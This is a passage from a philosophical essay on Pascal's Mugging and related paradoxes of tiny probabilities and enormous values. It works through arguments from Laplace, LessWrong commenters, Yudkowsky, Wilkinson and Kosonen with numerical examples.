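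In the same chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace applies this reasoning to Pascal's Wager, which a mathematician named Craig had put into geometric form. Witnesses promise, on God's authority, an infinity of happy lives to anyone who does as they say. Laplace treats the possible numbers of happy lives as numbers in an urn. Since a liar wants to promise as much as he can, Laplace gives him a one-half chance of naming the highest. If there are n numbers and the witness lies with probability q, Laplace finds that the promise is true with a probability below

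1/(1 + nq/2).

Multiplying by n gives an expected reward of less than 2/q happy lives, however large n is. Laplace concludes that this finite bound destroys Pascal's argument.

The expected reward may still be worth having, however. If q is 1/10, it approaches 18 happy lives as n grows, which would justify a considerable sacrifice. If the witness lies 999 times in 1,000, it approaches about 0.002 of a life. Whether to accept now depends on the witness's honesty and hardly at all on how much he promises.

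Laplace's proof also needs the urn. Each of the n numbers has a 1/n chance of being drawn, so the largest promise is improbable in exact proportion to its size before the witness speaks. The liar's interest matters because it keeps the corresponding lie from becoming improbable at the same rate. But the mugging has no equivalent of the urn. The Solomonoff prior gives a real threat to 3^^^^3 people a probability far higher than 1/3^^^^3, and suspicion of liars can't make up the difference.

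### A street full of muggers

HopeFox, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, shows why it can't. HopeFox agrees with Polymeron that a higher number makes a lie more likely, and then imagines as many liars as anyone could want. Muggers mob the victim whenever he steps outside. Chain letters fill his mailbox, and popups on his screen tell him to click a link or 3^^^^3 people will die. In any given minute, he has a 0.5 chance of receiving a false threat of this kind. (People do make such threats for fun. One reader in the thread threatens vast disutility unless at least five people upvote the comment within a day, and another reports having tried the mugging in Berlin.)

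Let x be the chance, in any given minute, that a genuine mugger makes this threat to him. When a threat arrives, the probability that it is genuine is

x/(0.5 + x),

which is about 2x, because x is tiny. HopeFox concludes that if 2x × 3^^^^3 is anywhere near 1, the victim can only pay up. Studying the psychology of fraudsters tells him a good deal about the 0.5 but nothing about x.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. If the chance of a false threat in that minute is y instead of 0.5, and at most one threat arrives, the probability that a threat is genuine is x/(x + y). Since x + y can't exceed 1, suspicion of liars can't push this probability below x, the prior probability that a genuine mugger makes this very threat. In HopeFox's crowded street, raising y from 0.5 to almost 1 only halves the result, from 2x to x. Laplace's answer when he is most suspicious of the witness, 9/1,008,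 likewise stays above the 9/10,000 chance that a truthful witness would announce 79.

Other sources of false alarms don't change this. One commenter observes that errors in reasoning produce extremely large numbers disproportionately often, so anyone who gets one should recheck his calculations. This is sensible, but errors only add to y. Another reader imagines a mugger with a long record of keeping his word about small threats. Someone answers that compulsive lying caused by a brain disease would still be an enormously more probable explanation than magic, and gets the reply that "enormously higher probability is not 1."

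An example with ordinary numbers shows how much suspicion helps before it reaches the limit. Suppose a company receives e-mails demanding $5 and threatening $10 million of damage. On any day, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a genuine attacker sends one, and he will do the damage if and only if the company refuses to pay. Assume that paying doesn't attract more e-mails and that the company cares only about its expected losses.

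| Chance of a false e-mail that day | Probability that an e-mail is genuine | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | $5,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 101 | about $99,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 | about $1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 500,000 | about $20 |
| Almost 1 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about $10 |

Hoaxes cut the expected loss from $5 million to $10, but the company should still pay the $5 in every row. With a hoax every other day, it would spend about $2.5 million over a million days to avoid one loss of $10 million. If the attacker had threatened only $4 million, the expected loss in the bottom row would be $4, and the company should refuse. Suspicion can change the decision when the expected loss is close to the payment, but a mugger who can name any number can raise the expected loss far above the payment, unless x falls as he raises the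 number.

A mugger who knew whom the victim suspected might find a number that arouses less suspicion. The y in the formula is the chance of a false threat with this particular number, and these chances can't add up to more than 1 across all numbers. If the victim receives a false threat of 3^^^^3 in half of his minutes, only the other half is left for all other false threats. A mugger might do better with 3^^^^3 + 41, which is almost as easy to describe but which few liars would think of. The victim can reply that a liar who reads credences would think of it, and he can raise his y for that number too, but x is still the lower limit.

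HopeFox's victim would also soon run out of money. A 0.5 chance of a false threat every minute comes to about 720 a day, and paying five dollars for each would cost $3,600. He might do better to save his five dollars for a more important threat. One commenter proposes telling the mugger this, since a first mugging makes a second more likely and the next mugger may add another arrow to his number. That gives the victim a reason to refuse the current mugger, but as someone remarks elsewhere in the thread, a person who plans his life around future muggings is hardly disagreeing with the argument.

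### What would such a being want with five dollars?

Polymeron's answer to HopeFox concerns genuine muggers, so it bears on x. Someone who can kill one person might well want five dollars. But a being that can torture 3^^^3 people from outside the Matrix can presumably create money from nothing, and has more influence than money could buy. If it wants submission, it could create a person who was sure to give in, so it is unclear why it would approach this victim. Perhaps it could also predict his answer, as Omega would, and then it is unclear why it asks. The more power the mugger claims, the harder its demand is to explain. A reply calls this the "What does God need with a starship?" problem, after a question in a *Star Trek* film.

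Commenters make similar points throughout the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*. One says that a person who goes to great lengths to make a nickel is probably not Warren Buffett, and that the chance that he has N dollars falls sharply as N increases. Another asks why a lord of the Matrix wouldn't alter the victim's mind so that he wanted to hand over the five dollars.

The mugger could try to make his story more believable by asking for more. One commenter thinks it just about possible that someone would kill a few hundred people for five dollars, since wrecking a train would not cost much, but says that a bigger threat needs a bigger demand to stay plausible. A large demand gives the victim another reason to refuse, since his resources might do more good elsewhere. In the rule for paying, c rises along with N. But the victim's resources are limited and N is not, so the mugger can ask for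 everything the victim owns and still name a threat that outweighs it.

A genuine mugger might also exaggerate. Another commenter asks why someone who really could destroy vast populations wouldn't multiply the figure by ten or a hundred and demand six dollars, or ten. A reply points out that 3^^^3 is already far more than he needs to get five dollars, so he might as well tell the truth. The possibility of exaggeration helps the victim little, because even if the mugger has overstated his powers a hundredfold, a hundredth of 3^^^3 lives is still at stake.

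Polymeron's questions show that a threat can count as evidence against the powers it mentions. As one commenter says, if someone with reality-breaking powers would be less likely than an ordinary person to make such a statement, the statement makes it less likely that the speaker has them. Suppose one stranger in a million has these powers, and one in a thousand of those who do would demand five dollars in this way, compared with one in a hundred of those who don't. The demand then lowers the probability that this stranger has the powers from one in a million to about one in ten million.

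But p(N) can go up even as the victim comes to think it less likely that the stranger has any powers. Before the stranger spoke, the victim had no reason to think that giving him five dollars would save anyone, so p(N) was about zero. Now there is a one-in-ten-million chance that the stranger has the powers and has tied their use to the five dollars. If he would act on the threat, p(N) is about one in ten million.

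### Does pettiness fade as power grows?

Polymeron's second argument persuaded HopeFox, who turned it into a formula. The expected number of deaths depends on N × f(N) × g(N), where f(N) is the chance that someone exists who can kill N people at will, and g(N) is the chance that such a being would use this threat to get five dollars. HopeFox grants that f(N) may fall only slowly for numbers like 3^^^^3, because they are easy to describe. But g(N) should fall roughly as 1/N, since the more power someone has, the less likely he is to make such a petty threat. It should fall even faster if very powerful beings are more likely to reward refusal or punish payment. HopeFox was "pretty satisfied" that the product tends to zero.

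This is believable for ordinary numbers. Someone who could kill 1,000 people may well be less interested in five dollars than someone who could kill ten. But once a being can make its own money, five dollars is worth nothing to it, and more power can't lower that value further. For HopeFox's product to stay small, g(N) must still fall by an enormous factor between a being that can kill 3^^^3 people and one that can kill 3^^^^3, although neither has any use for the money.

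If such a being demands five dollars, it must have some other reason, such as whim, cruelty or a rule it follows. Such reasons needn't become rarer as N increases. "A powerful being who makes petty threats" is also a short description, and the Solomonoff prior penalises only length. Suppose it takes forty extra bits to specify that a being demands five dollars regardless of its power. This divides the probability by 2^40, or about a trillion, so g(N) never falls below about one in a trillion.

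For example, suppose f(N) is one in a billion for every N. Suppose also that most powerful beings lose interest in five dollars even faster than HopeFox expects, so that they contribute 1/N² to g(N).

| N | N × f(N) × g(N) without petty beings | N × f(N) × g(N) if one in a trillion is petty at any N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−10 | about 10^−10 |
| 1,000 | 10^−12 | about 10^−12 |
| 10^6 | 10^−15 | 2 × 10^−15 |
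| 10^12 | 10^−21 | about 10^−9 |
| 10^22 | 10^−31 | about 10 |

For threats of up to a million lives, larger numbers make the threat less worrying, as Polymeron and HopeFox predict. Above a million, the petty beings dominate, and the product rises without limit. If paying costs the equivalent of one life, the victim should pay once N exceeds about 10^21. Polymeron suggested testing an AI by presenting it with larger and larger claims to see whether their expected value falls. In this case, a test that stopped at a million lives would have shown the fall but not the later rise.

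Polymeron also says that every increase in the claimed stakes requires many further assumptions about the mugger. But even a very long list of assumptions lowers the probability much less than the mugger can raise the stakes. A million independent assumptions, each with a probability of one half, would together have a probability of about 1 in 10^301,030, which is still far too high to offset stakes of even a tower of four threes.

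Gwern describes another source of petty muggers in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. A perverse god controls most of the utility in the universe and sends out many muggers, only one of whom will deliver. Gwern asks whether the victim should become more hopeful each time a mugger fails, but finds the argument weak because, in a similar story, the god's prize might expire unclaimed. If the god sends a million muggers and the victim can't tell them apart, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the one who delivers, whether he offers a thousand happy days or 3^^^^3. The victim's low credence in the god reduces p(N), but not in proportion to N.

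Another commenter doubts that a petty being would carry out its threat. Once the victim has refused, killing people brings in no money, and the victim may have no way to check whether anyone died. The commenter also doubts that an entity that spent resources on such things would survive long enough to meet anyone. These doubts grow with N if killing more people takes more resources. But the mugger claims to have magic powers, and if they let him kill 3^^^^3 people as easily as ten, the doubts lower g(N) by some large factor that doesn't depend on N.

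A victim who relies on HopeFox's formula therefore has to believe that beings who are both powerful and petty become rarer at least as fast as N grows, and their motives give him little reason to think so. A common argument for reducing the probability in proportion to N is that one person's choice could seldom decide so many fates, but this would apply whatever the mugger wanted. The victim could adopt probabilities that small anyway, though Yudkowsky warns in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that the victim would then apparently have to keep disbelieving the mugger even after an astonishing display of power.

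### Could it be a test?

Polymeron also suggests that a genuine mugger might be testing the victim's rationality and intend to punish him severely for paying. Let u be the probability that the mugger kills N people only if the victim refuses, and v the probability that he kills them only if the victim pays. Then p(N) = u − v. If v is larger than u, paying does more expected harm than refusing, and a bigger threat is a stronger reason to keep the five dollars.

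Another commenter doesn't see why everyone treats the chance of meeting such a trickster as zero, and admits that if they became a god, they would be tempted to demand five dollars from people under threat of torture and then torture only those who paid.

A stranger who links mass murder to five dollars can raise both u and v. One objection starts from the principle that if an observation supports a hypothesis, its absence must count against it. On this objection, if a threat to do harm unless we pay were evidence that the speaker will do harm unless we refuse, we would have to suspect everyone who makes no threat of planning to do harm unless we pay. That doesn't follow, because the absence of a threat makes a trickster less likely without making an ordinary mugger more likely. A stranger who says nothing will almost certainly kill nobody, whatever we do.

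One commenter thinks the most plausible explanation for a Pascal's Mugging is that someone is checking whether our simulation makes coherent expected utility calculations and will terminate it if it fails. Such an examiner would presumably punish the victim for refusing to pay. To know whether a possible test is a reason to pay or to refuse, the victim has to guess which choice the examiner considers rational, and that is the question he was trying to settle in the first place.

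It is hard to guess well about a being so unlike us. One commenter says that if the mugger isn't human, we can't judge him by how often people keep their word, and that if he is human, he has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit. Someone replies that even a non-human mugger is a sapient being, so his words should still have some connection to his actions, though a weaker one than in people. But if we can't generalise from people to such beings, we have as little basis for saying that they have no use for five dollars or that they enjoy testing strangers.

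Polymeron expects the connection between threat and action to disappear as the claimed power grows, so that u and v become equal and paying would only cost the victim five dollars. But to protect him, the difference between u and v would have to shrink at least as fast as N grows, and general uncertainty about the mugger's motives doesn't guarantee that.

A mugger who can read the victim's reasons for deciding that v is larger than u may be able to exploit them. Suppose the victim believes that very powerful beings do the opposite of what they say. The mugger can then threaten to kill 3^^^^3 people if the victim *does* give him five dollars, and the victim, expecting the opposite, will pay. This trick fails if the victim believes that such beings punish payment whatever they say. But he would need some evidence for that belief, and the mugger's threat doesn't provide it.

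## When the mugger proves his powers or is known to be Omega

So far the mugger has only made claims. Suppose he now writes down predictions for a hundred choices, such as whether the victim will turn left at the corner, order tea or scratch his nose, and gets every one right.

### What a hundred correct predictions prove

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second. A flawless predictor is certain to get all hundred predictions right, while a guesser with an even chance on each has a 1 in 2^100 probability of doing so. The record therefore favours foresight over guesswork by 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1, which is the highest ratio a hundred such predictions can give.

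Most real demonstrations would be weaker evidence. Guessing is easier when most people give the same answer. If 95% of people refuse a mugger, someone who always predicts refusal has about a 1 in 170 chance of being right about a hundred victims in a row. A swindler can also send different predictions to different people and drop everyone who gets a wrong one. If he started with eight billion people, he could give someone a run of 32 correct predictions, though not a hundred. A conjuror who swaps the envelopes after hearing the answers will get all hundred right. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of a trick he can't detect, the record favours foresight by at most a million to one, and another thousand correct predictions won't raise that limit.

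Even a victim who rules out tricks has learned more about the mugger's foresight than about his power or intentions. Suppose that before the demonstration the victim assigns a probability of 10^−9 to the mugger being a flawless predictor who can't carry out the threat, and 10^−20 to his being one who can and will.

| Correct predictions so far | Guesser | Predictor who can't or won't do it | Genuine mugger |
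|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 1 | 10^−9 | 10^−20 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 5 × 10^−12 |
| 50 | about 10^−6 | almost 1 | about 10^−11 |
| 100 | about 10^−21 | almost 1 | about 10^−11 |

After about fifty predictions, the last column stops changing. Both kinds of predictor were certain to succeed, so their successes give the victim no evidence about which kind he has met, and the odds between them stay at the original 100 billion to one.

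Still, the genuine mugger is now a billion times more probable. This hardly matters for a victim whose N × p(N) has no limit, because he should have paid before the demonstration. But if the product was a millionth of c for another victim, it is now a thousand times c, and he should pay. How much the product rises depends on how he thinks foresight and power are related. If he believes that nobody could predict him perfectly without running the simulation he lives in, a perfect record is good evidence that the mugger runs it, but much weaker evidence that the mugger's computer can hold 3^^^^3 people.

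### Hanson's leverage penalty

The mugger might do better to demonstrate his power directly. Whether that would work depends on a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. Hanson suggested assuming that situations in which many people get hurt have little correlation with what any random person claims he can cause. Yudkowsky agreed, reasoning that if 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so the chance that any one of them does must be proportionally tiny. He later named this the *leverage penalty*.

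*Pascal's Muggle* makes the idea quantitative with a counting argument. Suppose a person is solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes behind it runs through no more than ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. Suppose also that at most ten such events can decide a person's fate. Then at most 100 people can decide any one person's fate, and a world of M people contains at most 100 × M pairs of a person who decides and a person whose fate is decided. Someone who decides the fates of N people accounts for N of these pairs, so there can be at most 100 × M/N such people, and a person picked at random has at most a 100/N chance of being one.

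This caps N × p(N) at 100 lives, whatever number the mugger names. That cap is still high, since $5 would be an excellent price for 100 lives. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a victim who gives the mugger's promise a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 and calculates that $5 saves one life on average. The victim then offers a penny for saving only 3^^^3/500 lives. The probability of that is 500/3^^^3, so the expected benefit is again one life, and he pays the penny. Yudkowsky therefore wants to apply the leverage penalty on top of the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe, the cap drops from 100 lives to less than 10^−28 of a life.

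One commenter hoped to get a similar result without any special penalty. The probabilities of there being one person, two people, three people and so on must add up to 1. If the probability of N people were at least 1/N for every N above some point, the sum would be infinite, so the probabilities must fall faster than that overall. But individual numbers can still be exceptions. As a reply points out, the Solomonoff prior makes exceptions of easily described numbers like 3^^^3, and the mugger will pick one of those.

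### Evidence the victim can't accept

Yudkowsky objects to the leverage penalty with a story about a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (10^(10^100)) for five dollars. The victim declines because he thinks his chance of doing so much good is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then splits the sky open with blue fire and shows an image of himself at a keyboard. The victim now accepts that the mugger is running the world as a simulation, but he declines again because he still doesn't see any real chance that the mugger will save a googolplex of people for five dollars.

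His arithmetic is correct. If he had given something a probability of 2^−100, such as one particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses, he could come to believe it by watching the coin. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, he needs a likelihood ratio of a googolplex. No experience can supply that, because the chance that his neurons spontaneously rearranged themselves to fake the experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky estimates an extreme upper limit of 10^(10^26) to 1 on the evidence a person could ever receive, assuming a megabit a second for a century and at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in every bit. Those assumptions give only about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1, so his limit is generous. A googolplex is larger than either figure, and 3^^^3 is larger still.

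The same problem arises in ordinary science. A few days later, a colleague at the victim's physics institute shows him simple equations that fit everything telescopes have recorded about dark energy. He notices that, if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run about a googolplex of lives. People alive today could prevent all those lives by destroying civilisation, so each of us would have enormous leverage. He therefore tells her the equations must be wrong.

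At smaller scales, ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived will settle the fate of 10^80 centuries of life. The prior probability of finding oneself in that group is about 10^−68, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome. Looking around a room provides more than that, as long as very few other beings in the universe would see the same room. The penalty is a problem for the mugger only because he names a number so much bigger than the universe appears to be.

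Yudkowsky considers two ways to react to the hole in the sky. In one, the victim keeps his prior and updates on what he sees. He initially gave the mugger's claim a probability of 1/3^^^3. The hole is at least a billion times more likely if the claim is true, so the probability is now at least 10^9/3^^^3. Multiplying this by 3^^^3 lives gives at least a billion expected lives, so he hands over the five dollars while remaining all but certain that the mugger is lying. He would have done the same if the mugger had said 3^^^4, since only the strength of the evidence matters. Yudkowsky finds this better than ignoring the sky, but "a bit suspicious". The calculation also leaves out the penalty for complexity. With the 100-bit story above, billion-to-one evidence raises the product only to about 10^−19 of a life at most, so this victim should ask for stronger evidence.

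The other reaction, which Yudkowsky thinks would be his own, is to conclude that the prior was wrong. A person with good judgement should almost never give something a probability of 10^−100 and then see strong evidence for it. If that happens, they should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether they miscalculated the prior. Yudkowsky would pay the mugger and ask him how to estimate probabilities.

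The mugger can reply that he doesn't need to split the sky. Suppose the victim thinks the sky has a one-in-a-billion chance of splitting open, and would think the offer 50% likely to be real if it did. By the rules of probability, he must already give the offer at least a one-in-two-billion chance of being real. Yudkowsky accepts the logic but still refuses to pay. He compares himself to someone who gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true and then sees a lemma that makes it obvious. That person hadn't worked out everything that followed from his own beliefs, and neither has anyone else with finite computing power. Yudkowsky says a victim may revise his prior in this way, but only if the mugger actually produces the evidence.

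That policy stops muggers who only describe miracles, but a mugger who can read minds could exploit it. He knows which miracle would make the victim abandon the victim's prior, and he needs to stage only that one, which he may be able to do with special effects, without being a Matrix Lord.

Several readers thought the whole repair was a mistake. One called it a kludge that covers up a fault in either the theory of probability or the theory of choice, and wanted Yudkowsky to find out which. Another argued that probabilities should depend only on how the world might be, so anyone who dislikes the advice he gets should change his utilities or his decision rule. Yudkowsky had no better solution than combining the two penalties. He first called the problem "semi-open" and changed this to "wide-open" when a reader objected.

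### Threats without a crowd

The leverage penalty depends on the number of people affected, so a mugger who knows that his victim relies on it can threaten something else. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* suggested a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. If the victim cares about pigs but assumes he could never have been one, the number of pigs gives him no reason to doubt that he can affect what happens to them all. Yudkowsky said this example had made his brain explode. Another commenter imagined a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as 3^^^^3 human deaths, and others had already proposed threatening 3^^^^3 units of disutility without saying what they consist of. According to a later comment, the penalty works only if the victim counts the same beings, with the same weights, when he asks what matters as when he asks who he might have been.

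In another version, the mugger still says he will create 3^^^^3 people, but he promises that they will know they are powerless. The victim doesn't know this about himself, so if the story is true, he must be the person deciding, not one of the people created. Solomonoff induction gives this story a probability of more than 1 in 2^(10^50), and 3^^^^3 is large enough to outweigh even a probability that small. To keep the penalty, the victim has to insist that he might have been anyone in the story, including people whose experiences are very different from his own.

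The mugger can also get round the count of deciders and fates by spreading the harm thinly. In a comment on *Pascal’s Muggle*, the Lord of the Matrix says he is running a long series of simulated civilisations and making the same offer to a few people in each. Anyone who pays $5 will save one person from a dust speck in the eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so it isn't strange to be among them. The count doesn't rule this out, because it depends on the assumption that few decisions settle how anyone's life goes, and here each later simulation receives specks from an enormous number of earlier refusals. Each refusal causes a googolplex of specks while making little difference to any one person.

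Another question is whether onlookers are free to believe the mugger, since they have no decision to make. One commenter imagines a few of them stepping forward to interfere, until calmer people realise that anyone who joins in will make success 3^^^3 times less likely. The best answer in the thread is that the mugger is himself one person with power over 3^^^3 others. Onlookers can doubt that anyone they meet would hold such a position, so they and the victim can agree.

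### An honest offer at known odds

Suppose the mugger is Omega, the victim knows he never lies, and he states the odds himself. The victim no longer has to decide whether to believe him, and the mugging becomes a lottery. If Omega says that paying buys a chance q of a benefit N, then p(N) is q, and it doesn't shrink when Omega names a larger N.

The suspicions in the last section no longer apply, and neither does the reply that *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends, which is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which says that every state of knowledge must have some limit that no event's probability times its utility exceeds. But the limit may differ between states of knowledge, and when Omega makes a trustworthy offer the product is qN, which is finite,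 so the axiom gives no reason to turn the offer down.

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) shows how far such offers can take a person. The person starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, Omega's agent will replace the lifespan with 10^(10^(10^10)) years and multiply the chance of getting it by 99.9999%, which lowers it to 79.99992%. The next deal is free and changes both numbers in the same way, and so on. Written as a tower of tens, the lifespan starts three tens high and gains one ten with every deal.

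| Deals accepted | Chance of surviving the hour | Height of the tower of tens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 3 |
| 1 | 79.99992% | 4 |
| 10,000 | about 79.2% | 10,003 |
| about 693,000 | about 40% | about 693,000 |
| about 2.3 billion | 1 in 10^1000 | about 2.3 billion |

Each deal looks favorable. Even someone whose utility grows only with the logarithm of his lifespan gains a lot from the first deal, which raises that logarithm from 10^10 to 10^(10^10) and lowers his chance of surviving by less than one in a million. But once he has accepted all the deals, he is virtually certain to die within the hour. The agent then offers to restore the original 80% gamble for another penny, and the victim gladly pays, which leaves him with the gamble he started with and two cents less.

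The agent has a second series of offers ready in case the victim has learned from the first. He raises the prize in the victim's 80% gamble to 10^^10 years and asks nothing in return. He then offers to raise it to 10^^(10^^10) years if the victim lets him multiply the chance by 99.99999999%, which is a far better trade than the victim accepted before. The agent plans to continue until the chance is about 1 in 10^^^20, and says that anyone who wants to refuse the series has to refuse a particular offer in it.

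The dilemma grew out of Wei Dai's argument against utilities with no upper limit. Someone whose utility for years of life has no limit must be willing to trade an 80% chance of a very long life for a 1/3^^^3 chance of a sufficiently longer one. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky compare the two ends of the path and observe that the likely long life is appealing however long the alternative. The path makes it harder for Dai's opponents to dismiss this feeling as a mistake about big numbers, because the feeling now conflicts with 2.3 billion others.

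Some readers tried to reintroduce doubt about Omega. One imagines a customer who asks for 0.000001% of the promised years in advance, as evidence that Omega can deliver. Omega refuses, because even that fraction is vastly longer than the life he would be risking. Another reader notes that anyone with so much computing time would probably simulate his own past, including this conversation, so the customer can't be sure he isn't in such a simulation. These are reasons to doubt that anybody could ever be in the victim's position, but they don't settle what someone in that position should do.

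Others said where they would stop. One would refuse at around 79%, after some 12,600 deals, because he considered a noticeably higher chance of dying within the hour a serious matter. Someone asked why he would choose that point over one very slightly different, with so much extra life on offer. The answer was that everyone's preferences are arbitrary. At least one reader found the final result of the deals perfectly reasonable.

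A more technical suggestion was to make utility grow slowly enough to offset the rapid growth of Omega's numbers. Suppose the victim's utility is the height of the tower. A deal that takes him from height h to h + 1 is worth accepting only if (h + 1) × 0.999999 is greater than h, which is true until the tower is about a million tens high. He stops there, with about a 29% chance of surviving. But an Omega who knows this can switch to the second path, where a single deal takes the height from 10 to 10^^10. As long as the victim's utility has no upper limit, Omega can always find a lifespan long enough to make up for losing one millionth of his chance of surviving.

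### Timid, reckless or going in circles

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) that this predicament doesn't depend on expected utility. They consider a chain of gambles in which each has a slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a much larger prize. Anyone comparing the gambles has three options. He can refuse some step, holding that no prize, however large, makes up for that slight drop in the chance, which they call timid. He can accept every step and agree that the last gamble is better than the first, which they call reckless. Or he can say that each gamble is better than the one before and yet the last is worse than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The customer who pays a penny to get back to his original gamble has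 chosen the third option, and Omega could take him through the same trades again.

Hayden Wilkinson argues for recklessness in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). By fanaticism he means the view that for any guaranteed benefit, and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so valuable that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the guaranteed benefit. He grants that this is hard to believe, but defends it by pointing to what we would have to believe if we rejected it. We would have to accept the timid step, at which a tiny change in probability outweighs any improvement in the prize. We may also have to accept that the better choice can depend on how well things went in places nobody can now affect, such as ancient Egypt.

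A fanatic in Wilkinson's sense doesn't automatically have to pay Yudkowsky's mugger. Fanaticism in this sense concerns a prize that grows while its probability stays fixed, whereas p(N) may shrink as the mugger raises N. If the fanatic has good grounds for thinking that p(N) shrinks fast enough, he can refuse the mugger and still accept Omega's deals. He has no such grounds for refusing Omega, so he should accept every deal and be glad of it, even though he ends up with a 1 in 10^1000 chance of survival.

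### A limit on utility as a target

The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* recommends replacing any unbounded utility f with f/(f + 1), which never reaches 1. The new utilities rank outcomes in the same order, which is why the commenter says that nothing is lost, but they can reverse choices between gambles. If f is 1 for one outcome, 3 for another and 0 for nothing, an even chance of the second outcome or nothing is worth 1.5 on the old scale, which is more than the first outcome for certain. On the new scale the gamble is worth half of 3/4, or 0.375, which is less than the 0.5 that the first outcome is worth.

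If f is years of life, this person would turn down Omega's first deal. The value of the 10^(10^10) years he might already get is so close to the limit that no extension is worth giving up even a millionth of his chance of having them.

Wilkinson's point about ancient Egypt applies to such a person if he cares about the whole world's welfare. Suppose his utility is V/(V + 1,000), where V is the number of good lives in all of history. He can add ten good lives for certain, or take a 1% chance of adding 10,000. If there have been no good lives before, the first option adds 0.0099 to utility and the second adds 0.0091 on average, so he should take the sure thing. If there have already been a million, the gamble adds about ten times as much utility on average as the sure thing, so he should gamble. He might therefore need to know how many good lives there were in the past before he can decide.

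A limit also has to be low to be useful. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal values his wallet at 1 Util, and Omega offers him honest tickets with a 10^−16 chance of winning. If nothing can ever be worth more than 10^16 Utils to Pascal, no ticket is worth more than his wallet. If his limit is 10^18, a prize close to it makes the ticket worth nearly 100 Utils. Omega can't get more than that by naming a larger prize, but if he knows the limit, he can charge just under 100 Utils and be sure that Pascal should pay. In general, someone who says he would never give up c for a chance of q, whatever the prize, implies that nothing could improve his situation by more than c/q.

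Omega also needs to know how close the victim already is to the limit of his utility. Suppose Pascal's utility runs from 0 to 10^18 and he is already within a millionth of the top. He has only 10^12 Utils left to gain, so a 10^−16 chance of gaining them all is worth 0.0001 Utils, and he should turn it down. But he has almost 10^18 Utils to lose. If Omega honestly announces a 10^−16 chance of taking everything away unless Pascal pays, he loses nearly 100 Utils on average by refusing. An Omega who knows this will threaten victims who are near the top of their range and promise rewards to those near the bottom.

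### A threshold as a target

The victim could instead keep his unlimited utility and ignore chances that are small enough. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) argues that there may be a principled reason to do this, since tiny probabilities violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but says the cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post had sketched one such reason. Maximising expected return makes obvious sense if you can play a game about as many times as it takes to win once. If the chance of winning is too small for that, you might rationally treat the stake as lost. Another commenter argued for maximising expected return even in a single choice. If you were about to become a random member of the population and cared only about not being murdered, you would want to minimise the expected number of murders. That commenter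 conceded that the argument doesn't cover cases where some outcomes are twice as bad as others.

Suppose the victim ignores any chance below one in ten billion, or 10^−10. Omega offers him a ticket with a 2 × 10^−10 chance of winning, which is too high for him to ignore. Because his utility has no limit, a large enough prize can justify any price, including everything he owns. A threshold therefore gives less protection than a limit on utility, which at least caps the price. The mugger in the alley can't set the odds, but if he can read the victim's credences, he can look for the largest promise to which the victim still assigns a probability above the threshold.

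Raising the threshold creates other problems. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* considers judging a gamble by its median result, the level it has an even chance of reaching. This in effect ignores everything in the worse half. The commenter points out that this rule prefers a gamble with a 49% chance of losing 3^^^3 and a 51% chance of gaining 1 to a gamble with a 49% chance of gaining 3^^^3 and a 51% chance of gaining nothing.

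The victim must also decide which events he will ignore when their probability is small. Suppose that on the second path of the Lifespan Dilemma, he ignores any set of dice rolls with a probability below 10^−10. The first deal cuts his chance of surviving from 80% to 79.999999992%. The rolls on which he would regret accepting have a combined probability of only 8 × 10^−11, so he ignores them and accepts. Each later deal lowers his chance by even less, so he accepts those too, although the rule was supposed to keep him off this path. After about 230 billion deals, his chance of surviving is itself down to 10^−10. One more deal takes it below the threshold, and by his own rule he should then treat his death as certain. He could avoid this by comparing each new gamble with the one he started with, but then he would have to remember every earlier deal, and a slightly different starting point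 would lead him to stop somewhere else.

Petra Kosonen shows in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) that people who treat small probabilities as zero violate two axioms of expected utility theory, Independence and Continuity, and that someone can exploit them through a series of trades. For example, Omega might exploit a victim who ignores chances below one in a million. The victim holds a ticket that gives him a 1.5-in-a-million chance of a vast prize if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails.

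Before the toss, his overall chance of the prize is 0.75 in a million, so he treats the ticket as worthless. Omega offers to exchange it for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, charging a penny for the swap, and he accepts. If the coin lands tails, both tickets are worthless and he has lost a penny. If it lands heads, his old ticket's chance of winning the prize rises to 1.5 in a million. That is above his threshold, and the prize is vast, so he pays a second penny to swap back. He now holds his original ticket and has lost two cents.

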